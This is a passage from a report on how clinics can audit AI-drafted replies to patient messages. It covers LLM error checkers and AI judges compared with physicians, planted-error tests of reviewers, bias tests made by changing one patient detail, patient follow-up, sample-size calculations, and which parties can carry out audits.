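Physicians and researchers first drafted a taxonomy of 37 error codes. OpenAI's o3-mini model then labelled the errors in 1,000 sets and proposed new codes where none fitted, and a physician reorganised the result. The final taxonomy has 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatisation, and accessibility. The codes range from a wrong name in the greeting to a missed escalation of care, as happened with the man's dark stools.

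The checker is a language model that works in two steps. First, it reads the patient's message, the draft and some data from the record, and decides whether the draft contains an error. If it finds one, it then assigns codes from the taxonomy and gives its reasons. An enhanced version also receives up to five similar past messages with the replies clinicians sent, filtered by physician, department and specialty. These replies give some indication of how that clinic usually handles such questions.

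Chen and colleagues ran both versions on 1,570 messages, and a physician independently checked 100 of them.

| | Checker alone | Checker with past replies | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error, of 100 | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Drafts with a clinical reasoning error | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Drafts with a communication error | 37 | 32 | 16 |
| Physician's 102 error labels that the checker also assigned | 30 | 59 | – |
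| Labels the physician did not assign | 102 | 75 | – |
| F1 score for error codes | 0.256 | 0.500 | – |

The F1 score combines matches, misses and false labels the same way edit-F1 does, so a score of 1 would mean complete agreement with the physician. The researchers picked about half of the 100 messages because the checker had flagged them, whereas it flagged only about a fifth of all 1,570. The 57 is therefore not an error rate for Stanford's drafts.

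Past replies clearly improved the checker, but it still missed 43 of the physician's 102 labels, and more than half of the labels it assigned were wrong. Of the 100 drafts, 57 contained an error, but the checker flagged only 36, so it passed at least 21 drafts with errors. It was particularly bad at detecting when a draft broke the clinic's own rules, because many of them are not written down. It also flagged wording far more often than the physician did. Because only one physician set the standard, some of the disagreement may reflect that person's habits.

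Chen and colleagues then used the enhanced checker to compare the 132 drafts that clinicians had used with the 1,438 they had discarded. Used drafts averaged 0.27 flagged errors, compared with 0.69 for discarded ones. Clinicians mostly avoided drafts that gave incomplete answers, used another patient's data or got the patient's name wrong. But a few subtle faults were slightly more common in used drafts, including missed escalation of care (by 1.1 percentage points) and missing advice on what to do if things get worse (by 0.4 points).

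Those differences are far too small to rely on. With 132 drafts, one draft is 0.76 points, so each difference amounts to one or two messages. The differences fit the idea that senders discard drafts for visible faults but send drafts with omissions, but they don't establish it.

A clinic could still use such a checker to choose messages for people to review. But it should not treat the drafts that pass as safe, or tell doctors that software has already checked them, because automation bias could lead doctors to trust the check as well as the draft.

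### Validating AI judges

An AI judge is a model that grades another model's output. In 2026, several groups compared AI judges with physicians. The most encouraging result comes from the Mayo Clinic, where Collaco, Wood and colleagues tested a judge on 1,285 answers that a chatbot gave to surgical patients (*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, 2026). The judge put 93.1% of the answers in the same category as the physicians did, but it passed 35 of the 357 answers that the physicians considered incorrect, or about one in ten.

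That judge was given approved medical guidance to check against and detailed rules for each decision. It ran on the same model as the chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the two may share blind spots.

AI judges do much worse when they have to decide whether something is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), DeLucia, Huang and colleagues had three models look for incomplete answers to patients' medical questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. When a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. A deployer that measured only how often the verdicts matched would miss these disagreements.

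Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), whose company sells AI evaluation, studied the problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes drafted from consultations. They took corrected notes and either removed one fact or added or altered one. Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored each flawed note and its correct twin. Counting ties as half, the judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed.

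Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times helped very little. It helped more to have the judge list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. One judge that worked this way flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones.

The same procedure might work for patient messages. A judge that first lists "back pain", "wants to take ibuprofen" and "very dark stools" is more likely to notice that the draft doesn't address the stools.

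Most of the judge's flags would be wrong, though, because serious omissions are presumably rare. If 2% of 10,000 drafts lack something important and the judge performs as it did on the notes, it will flag 74 of the 200 drafts with omissions and miss the other 126. It will also flag 608 of the 9,800 drafts without serious omissions, so only about one flag in nine will be right.

Combining several judges helps catch some errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

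A deployer should therefore validate a judge separately for each type of error, as *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends. A judge that catches wrong dates well may still be poor at catching missed emergencies. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting data, but 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports.

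The deployer also has to revalidate the judge whenever it changes the judge's underlying model. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), GPT-5 scored one set of diagnostic answers 15 points lower than physicians did, while Gemini's average score on the same set matched theirs.

### Planting known errors

Auditors can measure what share of errors senders catch by planting known errors in drafts. Reviewing ordinary messages can't show this share exactly, because nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners at the airport they studied spotted 88% of these pictures. At many airports,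 EU rules require screeners who miss too many to retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.

A clinic could run a similar test as follows:

1. Copy real messages and charts into a test inbox that can't send anything to patients.
2. Have clinicians correct the drafts, then put one error into a few of them, using both false statements and omissions.
3. Ask another clinician to confirm each error. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed this kind of check, often because the fact was still there in another form.
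4. Give senders the time they normally have, and count how many errors of each type they correct.
5. Show them what they missed.

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test inbox built at Johns Hopkins with 6,941 real messages. The inbox would suit tests of doctors, but the researchers used it to try out prompts. Deliberate errors can also be used to test the software. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers used scripted consultations containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors to see how many ended up in AI-written notes. A clinic could similarly put an outdated medicine in a test chart and check whether the draft mentions it.

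Planted errors have to be believable. The airport's screeners judged 34% of the inserted images unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The best source of planted errors is therefore a list of mistakes the assistant has made.

Bad drafts used to test reviewers also have to be fairly rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. But 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong, which is probably far more than in everyday use. Screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, so a test with many bad drafts could overstate how many errors doctors catch in a normal week.

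Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians who reviewed those drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. If the group of ten physicians caught 30% of errors instead of the 90% assumed earlier, they would send 140 harmful messages a year rather than 20.

The physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This suggests that doctors don't find omissions especially hard to notice, although how often they catch each type must depend on which errors the researchers plant.

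### Changing one detail about the patient

A clinic can check for unequal treatment by giving the assistant the same message twice with one detail about the patient changed. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains medical texts altered in this way. A language model swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound less sure or more expressive, and kept the rest the same.

Bias is hard to audit because a model's answer may change after any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style medical cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When they reanalysed MedPerturb with this kind of baseline, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method still found clear gender bias when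 models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

A clinic therefore needs three versions of each message: the original, one with the detail changed, and one with about as many words changed but its meaning kept. It should generate several drafts from each version and compare what matters to patients, such as whether the draft tells them to seek care and how soon. A difference is evidence of unequal treatment only if it is clearly larger than the one caused by rewording.

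Some patient details should change the answer. A reply to a 32-year-old woman with nausea may need to ask about pregnancy, for example, when a reply to a man wouldn't. The clinic can choose test messages where the detail is irrelevant, or ask clinicians whether each difference is justified.

Language is harder to test than age or sex because a translation changes every word. Two independent translations of the same message could provide the baseline, and a bilingual clinician would have to compare the drafts.

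It also helps to know how people respond to the same changes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares AI triage advice with doctors' answers. When the patient's gender was removed, doctors were right 83.5% of the time on average, GPT-4o 82.8% and DeepSeek 55.4%. Doctors may correct a biased draft or add bias of their own, so a full test would include their edits and show each doctor only one version of a message.

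### Asking recipients and following up

Patients know things that no reviewer can find in the chart, though they can't tell whether a warning was missing. In a short survey, the clinic could ask them whether the reply answered their question, what they did after reading it, and whether they think the sender had looked at their results. If the man had reported three days later that he took ibuprofen, the clinic could have called him.

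The clinic should survey a random sample of patients, including some whose replies did not start from a draft, several days after the reply, when they have had time to act on the advice. Many will not answer. The clinic most needs to hear from patients who are too ill to fill in a form, so a low response rate could make the messages look safer than they were.

Later events can help a clinic find harmful replies. The clinic can search its records for complaints and for patients who went to an emergency department soon after a drafted reply, for example within a week. A clinician then reads the message, draft, reply and chart for each case and judges whether a better reply would have helped. If a search of 10,000 replies finds 200 such cases, reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. Those cases probably include more harmful replies than 200 picked at random.

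The number of visits means little without this reading. A visit can be a success if the reply told the patient to go. The count leaves out patients who should have gone but stayed at home, and those who went to a hospital that doesn't share records with the clinic. Comparing visits after drafted and undrafted replies is also unfair, because doctors may use drafts for easier messages. Giving the assistant to some clinics earlier than others, ideally at random, would allow a better comparison.

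### How many messages to check

The number of messages to review depends on how rare the errors are. If p is the expected error rate and E is the margin of error, a simple random sample for 95% confidence needs about

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²**

For an error rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000025, or about 1,500 messages. The table uses a margin of half the error rate and a review time of five minutes per message.

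| Error rate | Margin, in percentage points | Messages | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1,500 | 130 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 15,400 | 1,300 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 154,000 | 12,800 hours |

A typical audit is much smaller. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for four types of error and how much harm each could do. A sample of that size is enough to notice common problems, but if 1% of the sampled notes had a dangerous error, the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 2%.

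If reviewers find no errors in a sample of n messages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for a sample of 300.

These numbers assume that errors are independent, which they usually aren't, because one bad prompt or hurried doctor can cause many errors. The variance formula for customer service agents' shared mistakes applies here too. If the sample has 30 messages from each doctor and the correlation between errors in one doctor's messages is 0.05, the clinic needs about two and a half times as many messages as it would if errors were independent. A larger sample also doesn't correct for errors that the reviewers miss.

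An automatic checker can reduce the work if the clinic samples flagged and unflagged messages separately. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 sent replies. Reviewers read 300 flagged replies and find 60 errors (20%), then read 300 unflagged ones and find 3 (1%). The estimate is then 200 errors among the flagged replies and 90 among the rest, or 2.9% overall. Pooling the two samples would overstate the rate at 10.5% (63 errors in 600). The estimate of 90 is rough, since 3 errors in 300 are compatible with a few dozen to about 260 among all the unflagged replies.

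### Who can do the audit

| | Can see | Usually can't see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Messages, drafts, replies, charts, complaints | How the model was trained, results at other clinics | May prefer not to create evidence of its own faults |
| Developer | The model and its test results, sometimes across many deployers | Charts, sent replies and what happened to patients | Bad results hurt sales |
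| Outside body | Whatever the other two provide | Daily working conditions | Depends on access, and sometimes on fees from those it audits |

In the United States, HIPAA generally lets a clinic use its own patients' records for quality checks without asking each patient. A developer may use those records only as the law and its contract with the clinic allow. An outside auditor can work under a similar contract or receive records without identifying details. Regulators can also obtain records for oversight.

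It is hard to remove identifying details reliably. The software Gleason and colleagues built caught about 95% of the identifiers in a test, so they still treated every real message as protected health information. They advise formally validating such software before any data leave the institution. Their software also masked some drug names by mistake. An auditor who received the ibuprofen case with "apixaban" blacked out could not find its most dangerous error.

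Current rules require very little auditing of drafted messages. California's notice law, the Texas disclosure law and the Illinois therapy law don't appear to require any. Collaco and colleagues point to principles from the US Food and Drug Administration and its international partners that call for evaluating how people and AI perform together, but such principles aren't binding.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to recognise automation bias and override the output. It's unclear whether a drafting assistant counts as high-risk, and the article doesn't specify what share of errors those people must catch.

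Only the deployer routinely holds all the texts and the chart, so it has to do most of the auditing. An outside body could still make the results comparable across hospitals without seeing patient data. It could write one set of invented messages, charts and faulty drafts for every hospital to run in its own test inbox, and hospitals would report only how many errors their staff caught. The body would need to change the set regularly, because hospitals would otherwise be tempted to train staff on the test.
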